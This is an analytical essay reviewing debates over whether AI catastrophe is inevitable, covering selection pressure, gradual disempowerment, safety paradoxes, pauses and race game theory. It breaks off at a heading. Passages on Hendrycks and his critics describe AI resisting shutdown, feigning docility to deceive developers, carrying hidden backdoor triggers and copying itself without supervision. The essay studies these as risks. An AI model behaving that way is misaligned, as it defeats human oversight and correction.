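Accumulated risk treats failure as bad luck. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, thinks that competition actively pushes AI in a dangerous direction. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
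2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential success: some variants spread faster than others.

These three conditions don't require genes, and AI systems seem to meet them all. Companies adapt the systems to different jobs, developers reuse the data and designs of earlier models, and customers and competitors copy whatever works. Web browsers already evolve this way. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built Explorer's replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

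Hendrycks then argues that selfish behaviour would become common. By "selfish" he means only that the behaviour helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. If one company forbids its AI to break the law while a rival only tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is an advantage. An AI that makes itself hard to switch off will last longer than one that doesn't. Companies that let their AI act without constant human checks will beat those that keep checking. On this view, it doesn't help much if some developers build AI that cares about people, because less scrupulous AI will outcompete it. The process could be very fast, since a generation of AI might last minutes.

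Lewontin's conditions do not settle which way selection pushes. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population. In its simplest form, when copies inherit the trait exactly, it says

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

Here *z* is how selfish a system is, *w* is how many copies it leaves, a bar means the average, and Δ means the change from one generation to the next. Selfishness spreads if selfish systems leave more copies, which makes the covariance positive, and dies out if they leave fewer. Whether it spreads therefore depends on who chooses which systems to copy and what those choosers want.

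Boudry and Friederich's main reply, in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that AI is domesticated in the same sense as dogs, because humans decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and have killed the ones that bit. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. AI development is also unlike blind evolution because it moves in large, planned leaps and engineers borrow ideas across product lines.

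Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated AI is safe. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. A more troubling possibility is that an AI works out what its developers are looking for and pretends to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection cannot explain where its selfishness came from. That is a good objection to Hendrycks's explanation, but it does little to show that AI would be safe. If an AI became deceptive for some other reason, its developers might go on copying it because they could not detect the deception.

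The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since argued that the comparison with livestock is too reassuring. One of their objections, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that farmers select animals for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of that than the AI does. Boudry replies that chess programs surpassed grandmasters long ago and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board, so it is poor evidence about systems that can write software or spend money.

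Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Some users of open-weight models will select for offensive power or for skill at evading filters. Boudry says dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and people who want different things will not all push AI towards the same selfish type. He is probably right about the average system, but on the fatalist view one sufficiently dangerous line of descent would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

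Müller and his co-authors also mention hidden triggers that survive safety training, though Boudry complains that they give no reference. Dung and Mai describe a 2024 experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Breeders can't select against a trait they can't detect, so domestication is only as reliable as the tests developers use.

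The two sides agree about the worst case, in which AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision. Boudry thinks this will plausibly happen at some point, by accident or malice. He accepts that trying to wipe such systems out could breed tougher ones, just as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He wants well-behaved AI to hunt down the rest, which only works if the well-behaved AI is good enough, so his optimism depends on alignment succeeding somewhere.

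Hendrycks is not a fatalist. He says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, and he discusses regulation and other ways to oppose it. A government that punishes companies for the harm their AI does can make the covariance in the equation negative.

### Losing control without a takeover

Another version of the argument does not assume that AI is selfish, or even badly aligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for around 70% of spending. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police officers, who may refuse orders. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, people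 will lose the leverage that being needed gives them.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to have less say. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put every state in this position, and that any company or country that insists on keeping humans in charge would lose ground to rivals. People might still vote and shop, perhaps in great comfort, but with less and less effect on what happens. In the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

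One institution may not be able to correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and the companies could use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that getting each AI system to do what its makers intend would not be enough. If they are right, humanity could end up powerless even with excellent technical safeguards.

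*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that this story includes only the feedback that pushes towards disaster. Its author, the philosopher Petr Jedlička, thinks that people who are losing their jobs and their influence will fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, in part to win rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so they will not all follow one path to the same outcome.

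This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička more or less concedes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help states stop unrest before it spreads. A strike works best while employers still need the strikers. This doesn't show that people can't act, but it gives them a reason to act early.

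*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, suggests that people could deal with these problems as they emerge. That is plausible in the early stages, but under the theory, people gradually lose the means to respond as well. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be so bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might govern better. A permanent handover would still end human control, but some people might choose it. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* found it more convincing that AI would concentrate power in a few human hands than that it would disempower everyone.

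Kulveit and colleagues do not treat the outcome as settled. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much influence AI systems gain, and strengthening human control of institutions. Their lack of a full plan in 2025 is a reason for pessimism but weak evidence that nobody will ever find one.

### The doomed climber

The most paradoxical argument is that safety measures can make matters worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. The bystander should refuse, because she may break a few bones if she falls now but will die if she falls later.

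Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur. (They count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

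It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument applies to AI because a system that seems safe stays in use and attracts investment, while its successors become more powerful. It doesn't apply to safety in general, because sterilising a scalpel does not make the next scalpel more dangerous.

The paper presents this conclusion as a puzzle rather than simply endorsing it, and considers three kinds of response, which it calls optimism, mitigation and holism.

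Optimists reject the first premise and say that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical switch, and this limits how reliable it can be. The second, the perfection barrier, is that each improvement in safety is harder than the last, much as hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. The third is that if AI helps with both attack and defence, the balance between them will fluctuate. Defence may be stronger most of the time, but one lapse is enough for a catastrophe, and the later it comes, the more powerful both sides will be.

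Mitigation means limiting the damage when safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to making an antiviral for a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think the same three obstacles apply to limiting damage on a very large scale, and that some losses, such as deaths, are irreversible. Mitigation may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. It can do harm even if the average date of failure stays the same, by making the date less predictable. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage is 125 units.

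Holists say it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. Some of them hope a serious accident would teach people more than a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. Others think the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a reckless gamble. The most interesting reply concerns a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Even if nobody can save the town or the city, it is right to save the village, although the first attack will then be bigger. In the same way, if AI is going to destroy humanity whatever anyone does, people may as well prevent the smaller disasters that would come first.

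They reply that nobody can be completely sure of Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. They add that preventing small disasters could bring the final one sooner by attracting money to AI. A fatalist cannot give the first reply, because it denies that catastrophe is inevitable. Anyone who believes it is inevitable is in the position of the person who can save only the village, and has every reason to prevent whatever harm they can.

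### Is failure certain?

The argument does not depend on safeguards being certain to fail. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end AI development for good, while a later one would kill all eight billion. A safety measure that allowed development to continue would be worth having only if it prevented the later failure more than 99.9998% of the time, and no safeguard is likely to be that reliable.

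But an early failure might not end anything. Let *d* be the damage from the early failure and *D* the much greater damage from the later one. Let *s* be the chance that the safety measure prevents both, and suppose that otherwise it prevents only the early one. Let *r* be the chance that, without the measure, developers carry on after the early failure and suffer the later one as well. The measure reduces the expected damage if

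(1 − *s*)*D* < *d* + *rD*

Since *d* is tiny compared with *D*, this condition is roughly *s* > 1 − *r*. If there is a 90% chance that developers would carry on, a safeguard with a little more than a 10% chance of working is worth having.

This is a problem for the fatalist, because the first half of the fatalist case is that competition will keep developers going whatever happens. If that is true, *r* is close to 1 and withholding safeguards achieves almost nothing. The climber's fall ends her climb, but the weights and the knowledge of how to train the next model would survive an AI accident. An early disaster is useful as a warning only if it can change what companies and governments do.

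The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Bottlenecking suggests that the yearly risk of failure can never fall to zero, and any fixed minimum makes failure certain eventually. But if that minimum were 0.01% a year, the risk would be about 1% over a century and would take 10,000 years to reach 63%. A failure could also be a terrible accident that kills 10,000 people but falls far short of human extinction.

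Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an accident becomes an existential catastrophe only if the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people cannot recover. Each step needs its own evidence. They define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, and note that the remaining safeguards may still be adequate even if capabilities grow faster than control. The gap may also already be too wide, even if it has stopped growing.

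The best-known arguments for catastrophe do not claim that it is certain. Bales and colleagues find little consensus on how likely it is, and advise readers to treat the arguments they review as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not to prove it will happen. One study they cite, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. A probability like that justifies a great deal of effort, but it also means that safeguards may well work.

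On LessWrong, one reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected more simply that a climber's chalk is a poor model for what many safety advocates want. People like Eliezer Yudkowsky are mainly asking developers to stop climbing. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument, if taken seriously, might support a ban on some kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware. Such measures make sense only if policy can limit how powerful AI becomes.

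## How critics think policy can change the outcome

Critics of fatalism have proposed several policies that they think could give humanity a fair chance. These can be compared using the four routes to survival set out by Cappelen and colleagues, any one of which would be enough. The first is a "technical plateau", in which the science proves too hard, and the second is a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans the research. The third is alignment, and the fourth is oversight, which means detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

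### The trouble with each route

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI progress will stall permanently. AI systems may help to improve their successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of systems of roughly human ability could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and many of its weapons. Sceptics answer that bigger language models will never learn to plan, and that developers are short of human writing to train them on. Those obstacles might last for decades, but Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years.

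A ban has to overcome disagreement about the danger, the appeal of the benefits, and a race that nobody can end alone. It also gets harder as people build AI into their work and lives. Cappelen and colleagues see three ways a ban might still come about. Arguments might convince world leaders, perhaps because those leaders fear for their own power. AI systems might persuade people to stop. Or an accident might frighten everyone into acting, provided that AI was clearly to blame and engineers couldn't simply promise to fix the fault. Larger accidents are more likely to produce a ban but less likely to happen.

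An AI could count as aligned without having excellent morals if it took no interest in people. It might leave for space and never bother anyone. But its makers would have no use for it, so they would build another that they could use. Because companies compete, useful AI will serve some people against others, and it will need resources that humans also want.

Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, as in the argument about the climber. It also has no stable level, because developers with perfect control of a powerful system would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

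### What fatalism demands

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each route fails:

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

Here *s*₁ is the chance of a technical plateau, *s*₂ is the chance of a ban if there is no plateau, and so on. Each chance is conditional on all the earlier routes having failed, so the formula works whether or not the routes are independent.

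A pessimist who gives each of the four routes to survival a 10% chance of working puts the chance of doom at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each route has a 50% chance, doom is 6.25% likely, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01% likely. Someone who hopes mainly for a ban might give it a 30% chance and the other three routes 5%, 20% and 10%, which makes doom about 48% likely. Cappelen and colleagues use such calculations to argue against optimists. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance, alignment and oversight together need a 75% chance to keep the chance of doom at 5%.

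By the same calculation, doom is 99% likely only if each of the four routes to survival has about a 0.25% chance, because 0.9975⁴ is about 0.99. If the chances are unequal, they can still add up to only about 1%. So a fatalist has to be, on average, forty times more pessimistic about the routes than someone who gives each one 10%, which already makes doom more likely than not. The difficulties above are good reasons to give a route only 10%, or perhaps 3%, but it is hard to see how they could justify 0.25%.

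A fatalist may answer that the failures share a cause, because the same competition that prevents a ban will also leave alignment and oversight with too little time and money. That would make alignment and oversight less likely to succeed, but the fatalist still has to show that competition almost always makes them fail.

These estimates also mix good and bad policies. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the chance of doom given a particular strategy may be a better guide to choosing one. In the pessimist's case, a campaign that raised the chance of a ban from 10% to 50% would lower the chance of doom from 66% to 36%.

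### The exchange in *Philosophy of AI*

The journal that published the survival stories also printed four responses, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to each.

Leonard Dung pointed out a missing route to survival, in which there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the rest. If the list of routes is incomplete, the formula gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept both points but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They say that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, he will rarely stay away for some other reason. This comparison favours their case, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of superintelligence.

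Critics are unsure whether many AI systems would be safer than one. If half were aligned and all of them bargained peacefully, humanity might keep about half the world's resources, which is better than an even chance of keeping all or none of them. But the systems might fight, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities.

Rory Svarc argues that conflict need not end in destruction, since countries have conflicting goals but rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, and that people could not deter a superintelligence. But they also say they never claimed that alignment was very unlikely, or that their objections proved it would fail.

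Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that the shock of mass unemployment could lead to a ban, so rapid automation might make people safer. Cappelen and colleagues are doubtful, because labour unrest has usually delayed machines rather than stopped them. They mention one exception in New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol, partly due to fears of automation when the law was passed. Unemployed Americans also have little influence over Chinese policy, and the more widely businesses use AI, the harder it becomes to remove.

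Kate Vredenburgh worried about risks that build up so gradually that no single year's progress seems alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but answer that each year of development makes later development more likely, so a cautious government should count that effect too. They add that a ban in Europe alone would do little to reduce the danger.

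### Halting

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book makes the best-known case for a halt, are conditional pessimists who want nobody to build superintelligence with methods like today's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes their proposal as a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, also wants a moratorium.

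The case for a halt is strongest if nobody can tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. Unlike every plan that lets developers continue under supervision, a halt doesn't rely on somebody being able to make that judgement. It is also simpler to explain and enforce than a rule under which officials approve some systems and forbid others.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Second World War in reply to the charge that a halt to AI development is impossible. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. If superintelligence threatens everyone, they argue, a similar effort is justified. The comparison shows that governments can make enormous efforts when they are frightened enough. But the war lasted six years and was fought against enemies everybody could see, while a halt might have to last much longer, against a danger many people doubt.

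How long depends on what people do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence so that researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith, the philosopher behind the 10% estimate mentioned earlier, expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on biology. Scientists would have to develop the enhancements, produce the enhanced people, and wait for them to do the work. Those people might also seek power for themselves.

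### Slowing and steering

Others would settle for developing AI more slowly and with more control. Katja Grace argued for considering this in AI Impacts' 2022 *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was puzzled that people who worried about AI dismissed the idea so quickly. In her view, they were willing to imagine building something like a god but thought it delusional to imagine coordinating a large number of people. She thought the first guess about whether slowing down was right should be a strong "probably", and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

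Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, developed the idea in March 2026. He wants governments and companies to create the means now to stop AI development if the evidence shows that they must. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios developers won't have enough unless they slow down. In his view, anyone who admits that such scenarios are possible but opposes all restraint is in effect saying "our plan is to die" if one of them occurs.

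A single developer can use its lead to slow down and work on safety, but only until its rivals catch up. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, though the others will continue. Carlsmith therefore thinks collective restraint matters most. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about agreements between countries, though still fairly pessimistic about both. An aircraft manufacturer has to show an outside authority that its planes are safe, and he sees no reason to ask less of a company whose product might kill everyone. He also thinks competition between countries may be easier to avoid than it seems, since each may prefer to hold back if the other does.

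He wants officials to set safety standards for each new level of capability and let developers proceed when they meet them, rather than impose one long pause followed by a return to the race. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but there may be no inspector that both the United States and China trust. If American developers showed an international body why their next system was safe, Chinese researchers might learn how to build it. Countries could avoid this by sharing everything or by approving nothing, but neither option appeals to whichever country is ahead.

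Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years. He is much less sure about decades, because better algorithms need less compute and are hard to police. But the first few years would be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest safety improvements first and AI could do much of the work. Even a short delay could then lower both factors in the fatalist's equation for a while, by making developers less likely to build dangerous AI during the pause and less likely to lose control of it afterwards.

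### Resilience

A third group thinks this debate focuses too much on the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend on people and organisations, because it takes time to redesign jobs, change laws and build trust. AI might find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They want institutions to reform so that the benefits arrive sooner, and society to become better at withstanding the harms. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk, and think alignment is only one of the defences people need.

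The case for resilience is strongest if restrictions fail to stop capabilities from spreading. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay in the same newsletter, argues that rivals can match a frontier capability within months. If restrictions delay the spread by only a few months, people should use that time to prepare. The essay recommends, for instance, that defenders get time to prepare for a new capability before its release. It also warns that a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary customers' access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology might bring demands for more such powers.

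Resilience has a major practical advantage over a treaty, because one country, or even one hospital, can improve its defences without waiting for the rest. It can also help when other policies fail. But institutions' slowness to adopt AI gives little protection against attackers, because, as the essay concedes, a criminal can use a new capability without redesigning an organisation or waiting for regulators. Resilience has a feasibility problem too, because it depends on good policymaking, which the essay says the American government is bad at.

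It is also unclear how society could withstand a hostile superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* avoided the problem by treating the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they test for it. In their first results, reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote, although the team notes that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers. Resilience has time to work if progress on open-ended research stays slow, but otherwise society may need restraint to get that time.

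### What a year of delay costs

Every programme that slows AI also delays its benefits, which Bostrom thinks could be enormous. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now, with a chance *x* that everyone dies, and never launching at all, then launching raises life expectancy when

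(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below about 97%.

In practice people can also wait. Let *r*(*t*) be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it after *t* years, and let *m* be the yearly chance of dying of something else in the meantime. In a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, a person's chance of living to see a successful launch is

e⁻ᵐᵗ(1 − *r*(*t*))

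Waiting a little longer raises this chance as long as

−*r*′(*t*) > *m*(1 − *r*(*t*))

Delay is justified only while the yearly fall in the risk from AI is greater than the yearly risk of dying before launch multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. A high risk from AI therefore doesn't justify delay unless the risk is also falling.

Carlsmith thinks delaying AI could easily reduce the risk by enough to be worthwhile, at least for a few years. In each year of delay, about 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, would die. For those who care about the survival of humanity rather than of particular people, the relevant risk of waiting is some other existential catastrophe, which he puts at 0.1% a year. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

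Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high. It gives the right life expectancy but overstates how many people die early, since most people alive today are not old. Suppose a five-year delay would cut the risk from AI from 30% to 20%. If developers launch now, a person has a 70% chance of surviving. If they wait, the chance is about 70.5% at Bostrom's death rate and 77% at Carlsmith's. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, it is nearly 80%. The same delay can therefore look almost pointless or clearly worthwhile, depending on whose survival counts and what death rate is assumed.

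For most of the values he tries, Bostrom finds that the best delay is short, from a few months to several years. He would rather developers pause after they have a dangerously capable system but before they release it widely, because they can then test the system itself. In some of his scenarios, developers should speed up until they reach that stage. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent.

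In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Several commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that those people also care about their children and about what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he would not endorse that view all things considered. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but it makes the 97% figure a poor guide to policy, because few people would accept a 97% chance of human extinction in return for a small chance of a very long life.

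Bostrom and the advocates of a halt may also be closer in theory than they seem. Under his model, the best choice is never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research hardly reduces it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that both conditions roughly hold for current methods, so much of their disagreement with him is about how fast safety can improve.

### How restraint can backfire

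Some drawbacks of restraint do not depend on how long it lasts. Of these, Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Ordinary regulation needn't put anyone in charge of AI, just as an aviation regulator can ground planes without building its own. But an international effort might merge all the leading projects into one, or rely on a single country with overwhelming military strength to police the rest. Searching the world for secret research on algorithms could require frightening levels of surveillance. Carlsmith points out that uncontrolled development might concentrate power too, and that extra time could help people prepare checks against it. He leaves open whether restraint would make concentrated power more or less likely overall.

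Restraint could also help authoritarian states. Democracies may lose their lead if they regulate their own companies and other countries don't. They may also lose it under an international agreement, if slower countries use the pause to catch up or learn secrets from the inspections. In the worst case, a dictatorship could gain a permanent advantage. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

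Pausing AI, or campaigning for a pause, could also cause a backlash. Bostrom describes how a pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If governments ignored warnings about AI and nothing terrible happened, those who gave them would lose credibility. A campaign for a pause might lead AI companies to unite against it and sideline safety researchers, or it might turn violent and make sensible compromise impossible.

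A badly designed pause has its own dangers. An exemption for national security would push AI development into military projects, which get less public scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained large models, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended, before people had learned to live with weaker systems. And a pause that politicians presented as temporary could become permanent, so that nobody ever got the benefits of advanced AI.

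These are serious objections to particular policies, but they do not support fatalism. A clumsy pause can make catastrophe more likely only if the outcome depends on what governments do. The objections do give critics of fatalism a reason to be modest, because showing that policy matters is easier than knowing which policy will help.

### Where the critics contradict one another

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith first about whether to work on alignment at all. Yudkowsky and Soares have said that humanity, at its present level of intelligence, should not attempt it. Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake to abandon this work and rely entirely on an international ban. If bans tend to collapse within a few years, the research done in those years might be people's only protection. But someone who thinks the research cannot succeed will see it mainly as an excuse to keep building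 AI.

The programmes also call for different approaches to accidents. Most safety researchers try to prevent them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safeguard that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the safeguard and destroys humanity. Anyone relying on a ban should therefore plan how to use an accident to bring one about, which Cappelen and colleagues call "accident leveraging". They stress that this does not mean causing accidents. It could still affect the choice of law. Licensing aims to stop dangerous products before release, while liability makes companies pay afterwards and may let more accidents happen. A policy that helps one programme can thus weaken another, so adding up the best case for each does not give humanity's chances of survival.

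The dispute about how much time restraint can gain is partly a misunderstanding. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives a figure of a few months for how quickly others can copy a capability that somebody has already built. Carlsmith's figure of a few years applies to a coalition that stops its own members from advancing and controls the chips that everyone else would need. Both figures could be right, because restrictions on a finished model might fail quickly even if governments could stop anyone from training the next one.

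## Does competition force every developer and country to race?

A coalition that controlled the world's AI chips could slow AI down only if each member would rather keep to the agreement than break it. Fatalists think no member would. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, so the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too strong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage to rebut it.

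### The prisoner's dilemma

Aschenbrenner's reasoning fits the prisoner's dilemma, a famous problem in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic decisions). Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace it to two mathematicians who worked at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk, even though they would be better off if both kept quiet.

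In the AI version, two countries would both prefer a slow, careful race to a reckless one. But a country can win by rushing if its rival goes slow, and it loses if it goes slow while its rival rushes. Carlsmith says rushing might look better in either case because each country expects its own AI to be safer than its rival's and wants to be the winner if there is no catastrophe. The fish farmers on Alexander's lake are in the same position, with a thousand players instead of two. Promises don't help in such a game unless somebody can punish the players who break them.

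The argument depends on the race being a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice even when the rival is certain to go slow. This holds for an ordinary weapon, which mostly endangers other people, but it may not hold for a technology that could kill whoever builds it.

### When winning can kill the winner

Carlsmith illustrates this with a race between two countries. Each country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

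He doesn't say how much the country values each outcome, so suppose it values a world order of its own at 100, its rival's at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each finishes first half the time. The expected payoffs are then:

- both go slow: 0.9 × 70 = 63
- the country rushes alone: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- both rush: half of 50 plus half of 0.4 × 40, which is 33
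- the country goes slow and is left behind: 0.4 × 40 = 16

The country does better by going slow if its rival goes slow (63 versus 50), and by rushing if its rival rushes (33 versus 16). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries go slow and one in which both rush, and both countries prefer the first.

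They may still end up in the other. If the country thinks its rival will go slow with probability *q*, going slow pays when

63*q* + 16(1 − *q*) > 50*q* + 33(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* has to be more than 17/30, or about 57%. A country that thought the odds were even would rush, although it would much rather that nobody did. So a stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it changes what a treaty has to achieve. Each side needs to be fairly confident about the other, and neither needs a punishment to keep it honest. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling here. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

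Now suppose the same country thinks AI is much safer, with a 5% risk if it builds first, 10% if its rival does and 2% if neither rushes. Rushing alone is worth 95, both going slow 68.6, both rushing 65.5 and being left behind 36. Rushing is now better whatever the rival does, yet both countries would still prefer going slow together to rushing together. The change in the country's beliefs about the danger has, by itself, turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of a slow race is held at 10%, this happens when the country thinks rushing alone carries a risk below 37%.

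*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives a general rule from a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If somebody does, there is a probability *P* that everyone is doomed. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss from doom. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause when (1 − *P*)*W* < *PD*, or

*P* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, *P* has to be more than 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The heads of several leading AI companies have named risks in this range or conceded that the risk is not zero.

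One commenter on the post replied that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom. A victor might shape the whole future according to its own values, and a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may believe that rushing will determine whether they die or live almost indefinitely. The post's author answered that few government leaders think this way, but that heads of AI companies very well might. This is a weakness in the case for optimism, because the formula uses the values of whoever makes the decision, and that person may care less about human survival than the public does.

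The formula does not include how bad losing would be, so fear of a rival cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear does make trust harder. In the example above, a country that thought its rival's victory as bad as extinction would value it at 0 instead of 40, and would need to be 66% sure, rather than 57%, that its rival would cooperate.

Companies and countries are hurrying, but they may not have checked what they would gain by winning. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, says that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. She compares her position to watching chess champions play aggressively and saying that it isn't a chess tournament.

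### How careful the racers will be

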